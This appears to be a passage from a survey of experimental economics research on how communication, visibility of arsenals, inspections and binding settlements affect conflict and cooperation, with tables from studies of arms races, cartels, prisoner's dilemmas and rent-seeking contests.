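Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) added an outsider to a game in which two players choose between a hawkish and a dovish action. The outsider knew something private about one of the players and sent a message that both could read. In one treatment, the outsider was a peacemaker who wanted both players to be dovish. In the other, the outsider was a provocateur who wanted the first player to be hawkish and the second dovish. The players knew which kind they faced.

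In theory, players should ignore an outside peacemaker, who would call for calm whatever the facts. An outside provocateur's messages can carry information and should make conflict more likely. In the experiment, however, outsiders did not choose their messages strategically. Hawkish messages made players more likely to make hawkish choices and dovish messages made them less likely to, largely regardless of what the outsider stood to gain.

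Evdokimov and Garfagnini interpret the message as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an outcome that people settle on because each expects the other to notice it. A public call for calm can serve as a focal point and benefit both players, even if it gives them no new information. But a call to arms from someone who profits from the fight can work just as well, and it harms both players.

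Giving an outsider the power to punish rivals may add little to what they can achieve by talking. In the repeated contest of *Communication and Conflict Management* (2015), most rivals who could communicate stopped spending on conflict, and they continued to hold back after they could no longer talk. An outsider who could punish them did not strengthen this effect. Communication was less effective when the rivals could not divide the prize.

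### Threats that cost nothing

A player can also use talk to scare off a rival. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, studied a game in which a defender meets eight possible challengers in turn. Each challenger decides whether to enter the defender's territory. If one does, the defender fights or gives way. A third of defenders are strong and always prefer to fight. The rest are weak, and earn 160 points by giving way and 70 by fighting. Challengers can see the defender's earlier choices but not the defender's type.

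The students first played this game without messages. Then the defenders had to tell each challenger whether they would fight. Only that challenger saw the message, so a defender could threaten to fight and then back down without any later challenger finding out. Since every defender wants to seem tough, the threat should carry no information, and defenders did threaten to fight 91 percent of the time.

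The threats still deterred entry at first. Only 38 percent of first challengers entered after a threat, compared with 83 percent in the game without messages. The effect faded once challengers could see how the defender had treated others, and by the later rounds they were slightly more likely to enter after a threat than in the game without messages.

Making threats also seems to have changed how defenders behaved. Weak defenders were on average 16 percentage points more likely to fight the first challenger than in the silent game. Even those who had already given way fought 17 percent of the time when they could send messages, compared with less than 3 percent without messages. Tingley and Walter suggest that some people dislike lying or want to act consistently with what they have said. They also suggest that a threat shows that the defender understands the game, since promising not to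 fight invites a challenge.

The evidence about defenders is weaker than the evidence about challengers. It comes from 16 people, and a gap of 16 points would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Practice may also account for part of the change, because everyone played the silent game first and the defenders' behaviour shifted early in that game, while the challengers' hardly changed.

The result contrasts with Charness's prisoner's dilemma, in which senders broke nearly all their promises to cooperate. One reason may be that defenders gave up less by keeping their word here. A weak defender who fights the first challenger loses 90 points at once but may deter some of the next seven, so in theory weak defenders should fight early even if they haven't made a threat. Successful threats benefited the defenders. Challengers who stayed away avoided fights with strong defenders but missed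 gains against weak ones who would have backed down.

### Saying exactly what to do

Firms that fix prices face much the same commitment problem as rivals who want to disarm, but their cooperation benefits them and harms their customers. *Communicating Cartel Intentions* (Andres and Bruttel, 2024) examined what such firms have to say to each other for an agreement to work.

Pairs of players acted as firms and set whole-number prices from 0 to 10 in each of 20 rounds. The firm with the lower price sold all ten units, and firms with equal prices shared the sales. Ordinary competition leads to a price of 0 or 1, and at 1 each firm earns 5 points. If both charge 10, each earns 50 and the computer-simulated customers pay ten times as much as at 1. A firm that charges 9 when the other charges 10 earns 90 in that round.

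After ten rounds, each player said whether they wanted to chat. In some markets, a five-minute chat opened only if both agreed, and they then risked a fine whatever they wrote. In others it opened regardless, and the risk of a fine depended on whether a participant acting as the competition authority judged their messages and prices to be illegal, which gave them a reason to be vague. Andres and Bruttel also varied whether the players learned each other's answers. These were the average prices in the last ten rounds:

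| Did both want to chat? | Did a chat open? | Answers shown | Answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only because both agreed | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Yes | Regardless of their answers | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| No | No | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| No | Regardless of their answers | 5.2 | 7.3 |

A computer program sorted the conversations into two groups by their vocabulary. In 39 markets the players were explicit, using words such as "agreement", "equal" and "profit" and naming particular prices. In 35 they were indirect, using more smileys and general words such as "high", but few numbers. After controlling for whether both players had wanted to talk and whether they knew it, indirect chat had no detectable effect on prices, while explicit chat raised them by a further 1.7 points.

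Naming a specific price may help because two people who both favour "high" prices can still choose 8 and 9, and the one who chose 9 sells nothing. A specific figure removes that risk and makes cheating easy to recognise. But the players chose their own words, so pairs who already trusted each other may have been both more explicit and more cooperative. The estimate is also imprecise, and an effect this large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time if explicitness made no difference.

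When players learned that at least one of them had not wanted to talk, chatting did not raise prices above those in markets without chat, even when the players discussed prices explicitly. Five of these markets had explicit discussions, and their average price was 5.0. When the refusal stayed hidden, seven pairs had explicit discussions, and their prices averaged 9.1.

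## Seeing what a rival has spent or built

Monitoring lets rivals who have promised to hold back check on each other, but it can also show each side when the other is weak. A player who sees that the rival chose not to compete as hard as it could has a reason to relax, but one who sees the rival's strength learns how a fight would end and may decide to start one. In an arms race, the size of the arsenal often reveals both restraint and strength, because a side that holds back also makes itself easier to attack.

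### An arms race with a first strike

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict* (published in the *Economic Journal* in 2021), tested the effect of visible arsenals on 228 students at Monash University in Australia. Each student played 13 rounds with the same anonymous partner. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a simple lottery, could buy one weapon for AU$1, and could pay AU$1.50 to strike the partner. New weapons counted from the next round, so in round 13 players could only choose whether to strike. The instructions called a weapon a "token" and a strike "deactivation".

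If the player with more weapons struck, the victim lost everything earned so far and 90 percent of all later earnings, and could not strike back. If both had the same number, a strike ruined both. A player who struck with fewer weapons ruined only themselves.

A strike cost the attacker AU$1.50 and earned no money, so a player who cares only about money will not strike in the last round. Weapons bought in round 12 are then useless, so the player has no reason to buy them, and the same argument works backwards through every earlier round. The equilibrium therefore has no weapons and no strikes, whether or not the players can see each other's stocks.

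This reasoning may not hold for a player who fears that the rival will buy a weapon every round. Matching those purchases to stay level costs AU$11 from round 2 onwards, while a strike in round 2 costs AU$1.50 and ends the threat permanently.

Abbink and colleagues ran four treatments. In two of them, both players started with no weapons, and they could see each other's stock in only one of those two. In the other two, stocks were visible and one player started half a weapon ahead. One of these also let the players trade.

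| Treatment | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on weapons | Average in pairs without a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible stocks | 13 of 29 | AU$7.22 | AU$10.38 |
| Hidden stocks | 3 of 29 | AU$7.60 | AU$7.96 |
| Visible, with a head start | 21 of 30 | AU$2.43 | AU$3.17 |
| Visible, with a head start and trade | 7 of 26 | AU$3.27 | AU$3.63 |

### Knowing when an attack is safe

When stocks were visible, players struck only when they were ahead. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a weapon every round, so neither got ahead and nobody struck. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the attackers struck as soon as they had one more weapon than their partner. Six of the strikes came in round 2, the first round in which anyone could be ahead. No pair went through the whole game with both players unarmed.

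When stocks were hidden, one player was ahead at some point in 16 pairs, and none of those pairs had a strike. The three strikes were between players with equal stocks, so they ruined both sides. One attacker struck in round 1 and later said it was a mistake. The other two struck in rounds 6 and 7, in pairs where both players had bought a weapon every round.

If visibility made no difference, a gap as large as 13 strikes with visible stocks to 3 with hidden stocks would appear by chance in about two of every thousand experiments. The gap in victims is smaller because each strike with hidden stocks ruined two players. Strikes ruined 13 of the 58 players with visible stocks and 6 of the 58 with hidden stocks.

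Visibility was dangerous because the stronger player could see when an attack was safe. A player who can see that the rival is one weapon behind takes no risk by striking. With hidden stocks, even a player who has bought a weapon every round knows only that the rival cannot be ahead. If the rival has done the same, a strike ruins them both. Visible weapons protected players who kept level, but secrecy also protected those who had fallen behind. In some theoretical models of a race to build AI, knowing more about rivals can also add to the danger.

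The rules made a small lead unusually valuable, because one extra weapon guaranteed a successful attack and ruled out retaliation. Players would be less tempted to attack a rival they could see was weaker if the victim could still hit back, or if a slightly stronger side could lose, as in a lottery contest. Abbink and colleagues compared exact knowledge of the rival's arsenal with complete ignorance of it, and describe these as idealised extremes. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when each side has a rough estimate, as governments usually do.

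### Did visibility make players arm more?

Players spent almost the same on weapons whether stocks were visible or hidden, averaging AU$7.22 and AU$7.60 respectively out of a possible AU$12. But strikes ended many of the races with visible stocks early. Judging from the averages, players in the 13 visible pairs with a strike spent only about AU$3.30 each. Some would presumably have spent more if the race had continued, so the AU$7.22 average understates how strongly visible stocks encouraged arming.

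Leaving out the pairs with a strike creates the opposite problem. Among the remaining pairs, players spent AU$10.38 with visible stocks and AU$7.96 with hidden ones, a statistically significant difference. However, with visible stocks, a pair usually stayed peaceful only if both players kept buying. Of the 16 peaceful pairs, 12 had bought as many weapons as the rules allowed. Most pairs in which someone fell behind had a strike, so they dropped out of the comparison. With hidden stocks, a player could fall behind without the partner noticing, and the pair stayed in the comparison.

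The peaceful pairs with visible stocks would therefore have spent more on average even if visibility had not made anyone more eager to arm. Abbink and colleagues treat the comparison as only suggestive for a similar reason. The effect of visibility on spending probably lies between the results of the two comparisons, at between zero and about AU$2.40 per player.

Most players seem to have armed out of caution. In a survey after the game, 82 percent of those who had bought weapons in these two treatments said they wanted security, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to strike. The high spending with hidden stocks supports these answers, though people may not like to admit to aggression. A hidden weapon does not deter the rival, but it still protects its owner against an attacker with fewer weapons.

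### A head start, and something to lose

In the head-start treatment, the player with the extra half weapon could strike safely in the first round, and nine of the 30 did. Another eight struck later. In four pairs, the player who had started behind overtook the other and struck. In total, players struck in 21 of 30 pairs, compared with 13 of 29 when both players started level, a difference that would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time.

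Players also tended to strike when the lead was small. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were half a weapon apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half weapons. Since each player could buy only one weapon per round, a player half a weapon ahead could be behind by the next round. A player one and a half weapons ahead could skip a purchase, watch whether the rival was catching up, and still be in a position to strike.

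Visibility may have helped keep the peace in these pairs, because the stronger player could see that the weaker one posed no threat. In three of the seven pairs, the player who started behind never bought a weapon. But Abbink and colleagues did not run a head-start treatment with hidden stocks, so they cannot show whether visibility helped. The weaker player also remained at the stronger one's mercy throughout the peace.

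Trade reduced the share of pairs with a strike from 21 of 30 to 7 of 26. In each round, the players had 60 seconds to divide AU$7 by moving cursors on a screen. If their demands added up to no more than AU$7, each received what they asked for instead of their lottery earnings. An even split gave each player AU$3.50, 10 cents more than the best lottery result and AU$1.80 more than the worst. A strike ended all further trade.

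They did not spend less on weapons, however. Average spending was AU$3.27 with trade and AU$2.43 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weapons also gave their owners little advantage in bargaining. In the peaceful pairs, both players ended up asking for exactly half in 89 percent of negotiations. Eight of the 19 peaceful pairs stayed only half a weapon apart almost throughout, although most strikes in the treatment without trade had come at that distance. In four of those eight pairs, neither player bought any weapons.

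Trade may have prevented strikes because an attacker now had more to lose. But the players also spent a minute of each round reaching an agreement, usually a fair one, and that contact may have built trust. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also did not test trade between players who start level, since Abbink and colleagues added trade only to the head-start game, which had produced the most strikes.

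### Feedback on what rivals spend

Visibility has a different effect in most contests, where a player cannot use a lead to ruin a rival. In *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) put 123 students at the University of Nottingham into groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. Each round, every student received 1,000 points and chose how many to spend competing for a prize of 1,000. Some groups played a lottery contest, and the others shared the prize in proportion to their spending. Under both rules, the equilibrium is for each student to spend about 222 points, or 667 for the group.

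Half the groups under each rule learned only their own earnings after each round. The other half also saw what each rival had spent and earned. These are the average amounts that the groups spent in the last 30 rounds:

| Prize rule | Own results only | Rivals' spending and earnings as well |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1,110 | 752 |
| Shared prize | 657 | 794 |

Feedback about rivals reduced spending by about a third under the lottery and raised it by about a fifth when the players shared the prize. Both differences are statistically significant.

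A player in a lottery who learns only whether they won doesn't know what their rivals spent, and so cannot tell whether spending less would earn them more. Groups given only this information spent more than the prize was worth in 59 percent of rounds. In the second half of the game, 70 percent of the players earned less than they would have by never competing. Players who could see their rivals' spending tended to move towards the best reply to it, which lowered total spending.

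With a shared prize, players can work out the group's total spending from their own share. Someone who spends 200 points and receives 250, a quarter of the prize, knows that the group spent 800. Groups without extra feedback settled near the equilibrium level of spending. Players who were shown their rivals' results could also copy the top earner. As long as the group spends less than the prize is worth, the biggest spender earns the most. If three players spend 200, 250 and 350, each gets back 1.25 points for every point spent, so they gain 50, 62.5 and 87.5. A player who copies the top earner will spend more, even though all three would earn more if they all spent less. Fallucchi and colleagues found that players copied the top earner to some extent, but adjusted more strongly towards the best reply.

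Even in the lottery, spending settled 13 percent above the equilibrium, so feedback did not lead to a truce. Feedback seems to have helped players avoid expensive mistakes, but the improvement took time. Fallucchi and colleagues report that a 20-round experiment by Mago, Samak and Sheremeta found no significant effect of feedback, and their own lottery groups did not differ significantly over the first 20 rounds either.

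The players also had little chance to respond to a particular rival's restraint. The screen listed the others by how much they had spent, without names, so a player could not tell whether the same person had spent least in two successive rounds. But holding back was less dangerous than in the arms race. Everyone began the next round with another 1,000 points, so a player who spent little in one round was no weaker in the next.

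### Choosing to compete in secret

In a follow-up to the lottery treatments, each player could buy public tokens, which rivals would see, or private ones, which they would not. Both kinds cost the same and gave the same chance of winning. Private tokens made up 70 percent of spending in the first 30 rounds and 88 percent in the last 30. With so little to learn from, groups spent an average of 1,196 points in the later rounds. That was close to the 1,110 spent by groups that saw only their own results and far above the 752 spent by groups that saw everything.

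The players kept their spending secret, although they would probably have wasted less if all of it had been public. A single player had little to gain from openness, however. Someone who bought 100 public tokens might also have bought 500 private ones, so players could prove that they were competing hard but not that they were holding back. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence on whether rivals would accept a rule that revealed everyone's spending, or agree to inspections on request.

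Rivals can also learn about each other during a contest. In theory, the effect of this information depends on the rules. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) shows that when players move one after another, information about earlier efforts raises total effort. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) predicted no effect on average total spending when two players bid in two stages and the higher total bid always wins.

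Goel and colleagues tested the prediction on 180 students at NYU Abu Dhabi, who competed in pairs for a prize of 20 dirhams. After the first stage, players in the four treatments learned either the rival's exact bid, which of them was ahead, whether the rival had bid at least 5 dirhams, or whether the rival had bid at least 10. In every treatment, the two players together spent 7 to 9 percent more than the prize was worth, with no detectable difference between treatments. Only the practice rounds kept the rival's first bid completely secret, so the experiment tested whether the amount of detail matters but did not settle whether some information is better than none.

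### Seeing that a rival has held back

None of these players had promised anything, so they had no agreement to verify. Abbink and colleagues tested the effect of making strength visible, and in their game a player could not show restraint without also showing weakness. Fallucchi and colleagues tested the effect of showing past spending, which revealed restraint only for the group as a whole. Duffy and Feltovich came closer to testing visible restraint by showing players an opponent's previous choice in the game of chicken. Peaceful choices became somewhat more common.

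*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) studied how much a player has to give up by showing restraint before a rival believes in it. The 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, played a two-round game in which each player was either "benign", with stag hunt payoffs, or "hostile", with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They saw their partner's first-round choice before making their second.

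In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator. For a hostile player, those two amounts were reversed. Either type earned 33 cents if both players defected and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Yoder and Haynes used the same pattern of payoffs in the first round but varied their size from a fifth of these amounts to twice as much.

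When the first round is worth little, a hostile player can fake restraint at little cost. At the lowest stakes, cooperating costs a hostile player about 7 cents and may persuade the partner to cooperate in the second round, which is worth 67 cents to a player who then defects. At the highest stakes, faking costs 67 cents and can't leave the hostile player better off. But a benign player who cooperates at those stakes also loses 67 cents if the partner defects.

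The subjects responded to these incentives. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first round were benign, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. Benign players also became less willing to cooperate as the stakes rose, so two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, high enough to deter many hostile players but low enough for benign ones to take the risk.

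Yoder and Haynes based the game on a theory by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which implies that benign players can always reassure each other at some level of stakes, however little trust they start with. Their subjects needed more initial trust than the theory implies. When only a third of players were likely to be benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Since every player saw the partner's first choice, the experiment can't show how much seeing it helped.

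## Inspection, track records and imperfect signals

A promise to hold back is easier to trust if the other side can check it. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) added inspections to a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Before the move that settled the payoffs, a player could ask to inspect the rival's level of armament, and the rival could refuse. Some versions also let players launch a surprise attack.

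### Asking to inspect

Pilisuk studied inspections as a way for players to communicate their intentions, but requests and refusals are both hard to interpret. A player who asks for an inspection may be ready to disarm if the rival does, may suspect cheating, or may want to know whether an attack would succeed. A player who refuses may be hiding weapons, or may have disarmed and want to hide that, because visible weakness can invite an attack, as it did when the Monash students could see each other's weapon stocks.

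Pilisuk found that players tended to use inspections to deceive each other. They also tended to attack first out of fear, even when the attack had virtually no chance of success. By contrast, when the Monash students could see the stocks, they attacked only when they were ahead. Pilisuk's abstract doesn't give the number of players or the rates of deception and attack, so it doesn't show how common either was.

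In two conditions, a stooge following a fixed strategy replaced one player. The stooge either copied the real player's moves (tit for tat) or behaved in a conciliatory way. Both strategies were markedly effective in moving the real players towards disarmament. But a stooge never panics, so these results don't show how two frightened people could move towards disarmament.

*Stepwise disarmament and sudden destruction in a two-person game* (Pilisuk and Rapoport, 1964) offered a disarmament game as a research tool that could include features such as inspection. *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, 1965) reported on 64 pairs of male college students who played a version without inspections 55 times.

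Each player had 20 tokens, with a missile on one side and a factory on the other. All the tokens started missile side up, and the players decided how many to turn over. Each factory cost its owner one unit and gave the rival two. If both players disarmed completely, each earned 20 units. If both stayed fully armed, they earned nothing. If only one disarmed, that player lost 20 units and the rival gained 40. After each play, the experimenter gave each player a note showing the other's choice.

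In the last five plays, 26 pairs were almost completely disarmed, 17 were almost fully armed, and 21 were in between. Half the pairs used plain white and blue tokens, with no mention of weapons, and their results were about the same as those of the other pairs. This gives some reassurance about the many experiments that describe arming in neutral terms.

Pairs were likely to end up disarmed if both players disarmed substantially in the same early play. If one player disarmed and the other did not soon respond, the pair rarely reached lasting cooperation. One student said he first thought his partner was stupid for letting him win, and later understood that his partner wanted them both to disarm.

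That partner had made a sacrifice to send the signal by disarming alone. Pilisuk and colleagues wrote that they were working on a version in which players could signal their intentions through inspections, without sacrificing anything. Such signals are easier to fake, however. Yoder and Haynes later found that early restraint was weak evidence of a player's motives when it required little sacrifice. This may help explain why the inspections in the 1984 game led to deception.

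The value of an inspection also depends on how fast a player can rearm. In a slower version of the 1965 game, players made 20 moves before learning the result and could turn over at most two tokens per move, in either direction. If an inspector had found a player fully disarmed with five moves left, that player could still have turned ten factories back into missiles, gaining 10 units and making the rival lose 20. With one move left, the player could have gained only 2 units and made the rival lose only 4.

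Pairs who began with the slower version were more likely to end up disarmed, even though that version had no inspections. Pilisuk and colleagues suggest that the slower pace gave players time to rethink the conflict. They also note that the players started fully armed, so 20 separate chances to act may simply have prompted them to disarm more.

### Comparing words with a record

A player can also judge a promise by how the rival has behaved before. Duffy and Feltovich's earlier experiment gave some players a message from their opponent and showed others the opponent's previous action. The follow-up, *Words, Deeds and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2005), provided both. Its 240 subjects, mostly University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, played ten rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, and never met the same partner twice in the same game.

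In each pair, one player was the sender and the other the receiver. The sender announced an intended action, and the receiver also saw what the sender had done to someone else in the previous round. In half the sessions, the receiver saw the sender's previous message as well, and so could tell whether the sender had lied. These are the percentages of cooperative choices by all players, with the first three rows taken from the earlier experiment:

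| What the receiver saw | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.2 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| Message | 40.0 | 83.5 | 56.4 |
| Past action | 40.4 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Message and past action | 35.4 | 78.2 | 57.7 |
| Message, past action and past message | 39.1 | 82.3 | 60.4 |

Adding the past action to the message did not significantly increase cooperation in any of the three games. Duffy and Feltovich attribute this to cases in which the two signals conflicted. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, players who received consistent signals did about as well as those in the earlier experiment who had received only one signal, while players who received conflicting signals did about as well as those who had received none. The pattern in chicken was less clear.

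The conflict between signals may not have caused all of the difference, because senders with conflicting signals were also different people. Many had just broken a promise. The sessions in which receivers saw the past message make it possible to separate these senders from the rest. The next table covers every case in the prisoner's dilemma in which a sender with a full record promised to cooperate:

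| What the sender did in the previous round | Sender kept the new promise | Receiver cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate and did | 152 of 179 | 77 of 179 |
| Promised to cooperate but defected | 7 of 93 | 16 of 93 |
| Announced defection and defected | 14 of 53 | 23 of 53 |
| Announced defection but cooperated | 9 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The record was informative, since senders who had just kept a promise to cooperate kept the next one 85 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who had just broken one. Senders who had openly defected were more reliable than those who had lied, but they still broke most of their promises. Receivers cooperated with open defectors as often as with senders who had kept their word, which suggests that receivers gave too much credit for candour.

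Promises were also more reliable when receivers could detect lies. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders kept 55 percent of their promises to cooperate when their previous message was visible and 45 percent when it was not. In the stag hunt, where they had little reason to lie, they kept 92 percent either way. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, overall cooperation rose only from 35 to 39 percent, which could be due to chance.

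In the prisoner's dilemma, senders lost more by keeping a promise than they gained from the good record it gave them. Receivers cooperated 43 percent of the time with senders who had kept a promise and 17 percent of the time with those who had broken one. A receiver's cooperation is worth 40 points to a sender who defects and 60 to one who cooperates, so keeping a promise brought an extra 10 to 16 points in the next round. But a sender with a 43 percent chance of meeting a cooperative receiver gave up about 21 points by keeping the promise. The record covered only one round, so there was no later benefit, though a longer record might have made up the difference.

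Some senders kept their promises even in the last round, when no future partner would learn whether they had lied. In that round, senders who had just kept a promise to cooperate and then made another cooperated 70 percent of the time.

### When a player defects by accident

The players in these games knew that every recorded action had been deliberate. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, studied a harder case, in which some apparent violations are accidents. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each time a player chose an action, the computer had a one-in-eight chance of carrying out the opposite one. Players saw which action was carried out for their partner, but not which one the partner had chosen. After each round, the game continued with probability seven-eighths, so it lasted eight rounds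 on average.

Errors this common make cooperation hard to sustain. Even if both players always intend to cooperate, at least one defects by accident in 23 percent of rounds, and they have only a 12 percent chance of getting through eight rounds without an accident. A player who stops cooperating for good after the first defection will therefore usually end cooperation even though neither player intended to defect.

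Cooperating cost a player 2 units. It gave the partner 3 units in the low-return treatment and 4 in the high-return treatment. In half the sessions, players also had to send a message with each choice, stating which action they had chosen. The messages always arrived correctly, but players could lie. These are the percentages of choices in which players intended to cooperate:

| Return to cooperation | Rounds | No messages | Messages |
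|---|---|---|---|
| High | First | 47 | 60 |
| High | All | 33 | 44 |
| Low | First | 39 | 28 |
| Low | All | 25 | 21 |

Messages increased cooperation both in the first round and overall when the return was high, and both increases are statistically significant. When the return was low, messages did not increase cooperation and may have reduced it. The drop in first-round cooperation would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, and the overall drop about 31 percent of the time.

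Arechar and colleagues attribute the difference to the incentives in the two treatments. With the high return, cooperation can be an equilibrium despite the errors, because players have enough to lose if their partner stops cooperating. With the low return, simple strategies of this kind cannot sustain cooperation unless players can see each other's intentions. Claims to have meant well are then less credible, and Arechar and colleagues suggest they may have made players more suspicious.

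Players told the truth in 78 percent of their messages when the return was high and 68 percent when it was low. Nearly all the lies came from players who defected while claiming to have cooperated. When players intended to defect, they admitted it about 60 percent of the time in both treatments, but fewer than half admitted it the first time they defected.

A high overall rate of honesty did not make the excuses reliable. In the low-return treatment, out of every 100 choices, about 20 were honest attempts to cooperate and 32 were attempts to defect with a false message. After the computer reversed one in eight of each, players claimed to have chosen cooperation in 2.5 accidental defections and 28 deliberate ones. Only 8 percent of these claims were true, compared with 24 percent in the high-return treatment, where more players were trying to cooperate.

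Players took account of this difference. After a partner defected but claimed to have cooperated, they cooperated and said so 33 percent of the time with the high return and 14 percent with the low return. In the high-return treatment, they forgave such a defection 52 percent of the time if the partner had cooperated in the round before, but only 16 percent of the time if the partner had defected and made the same claim in that round too. When a partner who had cooperated in the round before admitted to defecting, they forgave the defection only 32 percent of the time.

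Reliable information about a partner's intentions seems to work better than the partner's own claims. In an earlier experiment by Rand and colleagues, players saw both what their partner had intended and what had happened, and most responded only to the intention. Showing intentions also increased cooperation when the return was low, whereas messages in the Nottingham experiment did not. Inspectors who could establish why a violation occurred might therefore be more useful than a channel for explanations, though outside the laboratory, establishing intent is much harder than counting weapons.

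### How often an alarm is right

Inspectors can make mistakes too. Suppose an inspection catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of players who are complying. If 100 out of 1,000 players cheat, the inspection correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 compliant players, so only half of its 180 alarms are right.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. The probability that a flagged player has cheated is

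(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

A clean result is much more informative. Of the 820 players who pass the inspection, only 10 are cheating, or 1.2 percent. The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common cheating is, even when the inspection itself is equally accurate:

| Players who cheat | Alarms that are right | Cheats among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 10% |
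| 1 in 10 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 0.1% |

Alarms are therefore least reliable when an agreement is working well. If an imperfect inspection deterred everyone from cheating, every alarm would be false. The rate of cheating may depend on the inspections. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe mathematical models in which a potential violator chooses strategically, and the inspector looks for a scheme that makes compliance the better choice.

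### The danger of automatic retaliation

In the example with 1,000 players, retaliating after every alarm would punish 90 cheats and 90 compliant players. Repeated inspections make the problem worse. If false alarms occur independently, a compliant player is more likely than not to have set one off by the seventh inspection. If two compliant players inspect each other every round, there is an 81 percent chance of at least one false alarm within eight rounds.

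One false alarm can then start a series of reprisals. To a compliant player, the retaliation looks like an unprovoked violation. If that player also retaliates automatically, this seems to the first player to confirm the alarm.

Ignoring alarms would remove this danger, but it would also make cheating safe. Arechar and colleagues point out that players who reward cooperation with cooperation must sometimes punish accidental defections, or their partners have no incentive to cooperate. Making the response known beforehand may also help. In a theoretical model, Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, found that both sides benefit when one moves first, if that side is likely enough to detect a violation.

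False alarms also weaken deterrence. With the inspection in the example, a player who cheats faces a 90 percent chance of retaliation and a player who complies faces a 10 percent chance, so cheating adds only 80 percentage points to the risk.

A second inspection can make retaliation much fairer without weakening deterrence. Suppose a player retaliates only after two alarms in a row, and the errors in the two inspections are independent. The player then punishes 81 percent of cheats and only 1 percent of compliant players. Cheating still raises the risk of punishment by 80 percentage points, but the number of compliant players punished falls from 90 to 9.

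A second inspection can also prevent unnecessary arming in the stag hunt described earlier, in which a player should stay unarmed only if the rival is at least 75 percent likely to do so. Before any inspection, the rival is 90 percent likely to be unarmed, so the player should stay unarmed. A single alarm lowers the figure to 50 percent, so arming becomes the better choice even though half of all alarms are false. If a second inspection finds nothing, the figure returns to 90 percent. If it sets off another alarm, the figure falls to 10 percent.

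Many of the Nottingham players were similarly patient. Arechar and colleagues estimate that 56 percent of those who could exchange messages in the high-return treatment followed a strategy of retaliating only after two or three defections if the partner claimed to have cooperated. The estimate was 31 percent in the low-return treatment, where such claims were less often true.

A second inspection is less useful if it makes the same mistake as the first. A civilian factory that looks like a weapons plant will probably look like one on the next visit too, so a different inspection method may be more useful than a repeat. Waiting for a second result is also dangerous when a rival can use the delay to attack, as in the Monash arms race.

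## Binding and non-binding settlements

When players cannot break an agreement, they need neither inspections nor trust, but they still have to agree on terms. In laboratory games, binding settlements have prevented much conflict. However, players have rejected many binding offers that were worth more than fighting, and have kept some non-binding settlements that they could have broken at a profit.

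### Paying a rival to stay out

A drug company whose patent is expiring can pay a generic manufacturer to delay its cheaper version, and a firm in a patent race can pay a competitor to drop out. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested whether such payments prevent contests. In their experiment, one player (the proposer) could offer another (the responder) up to 60 francs to stay out of a lottery contest for a 60-franc prize.

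If the offer was binding, a responder who accepted it kept the money, the proposer took the prize, and there was no contest. If the offer was non-binding, the responder decided separately whether to take the money and whether to enter the contest, and so could keep the money and still fight. In a baseline treatment, nobody could make an offer and every pair went straight to the contest.

In the equilibrium of this contest, each player spends 15 francs and expects to earn 15. In theory, a self-interested responder should therefore accept a binding offer of just over 15, which prevents the contest and leaves the proposer with almost 45. If the offer is non-binding, the responder earns most by taking the money and then fighting, so the proposer should offer nothing and the contest should always take place.

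The subjects were 104 students at a private American university. They played 30 rounds, each with a new, randomly chosen partner. Those who could make or receive offers switched roles halfway through.

| Average result | No offers | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that entered the contest | 100% | 32% | 86% |
| Spending per player in a contest | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
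| Offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Proposer's earnings | 0.7 | 22.7 | 4.7 |
| Responder's earnings | 0.7 | 20.1 | 14.0 |

Without offers, players spent almost the whole value of the prize fighting over it. Binding offers raised a pair's joint earnings from 1.4 francs to 42.8, and non-binding offers raised them to 18.7. Both increases are statistically significant.

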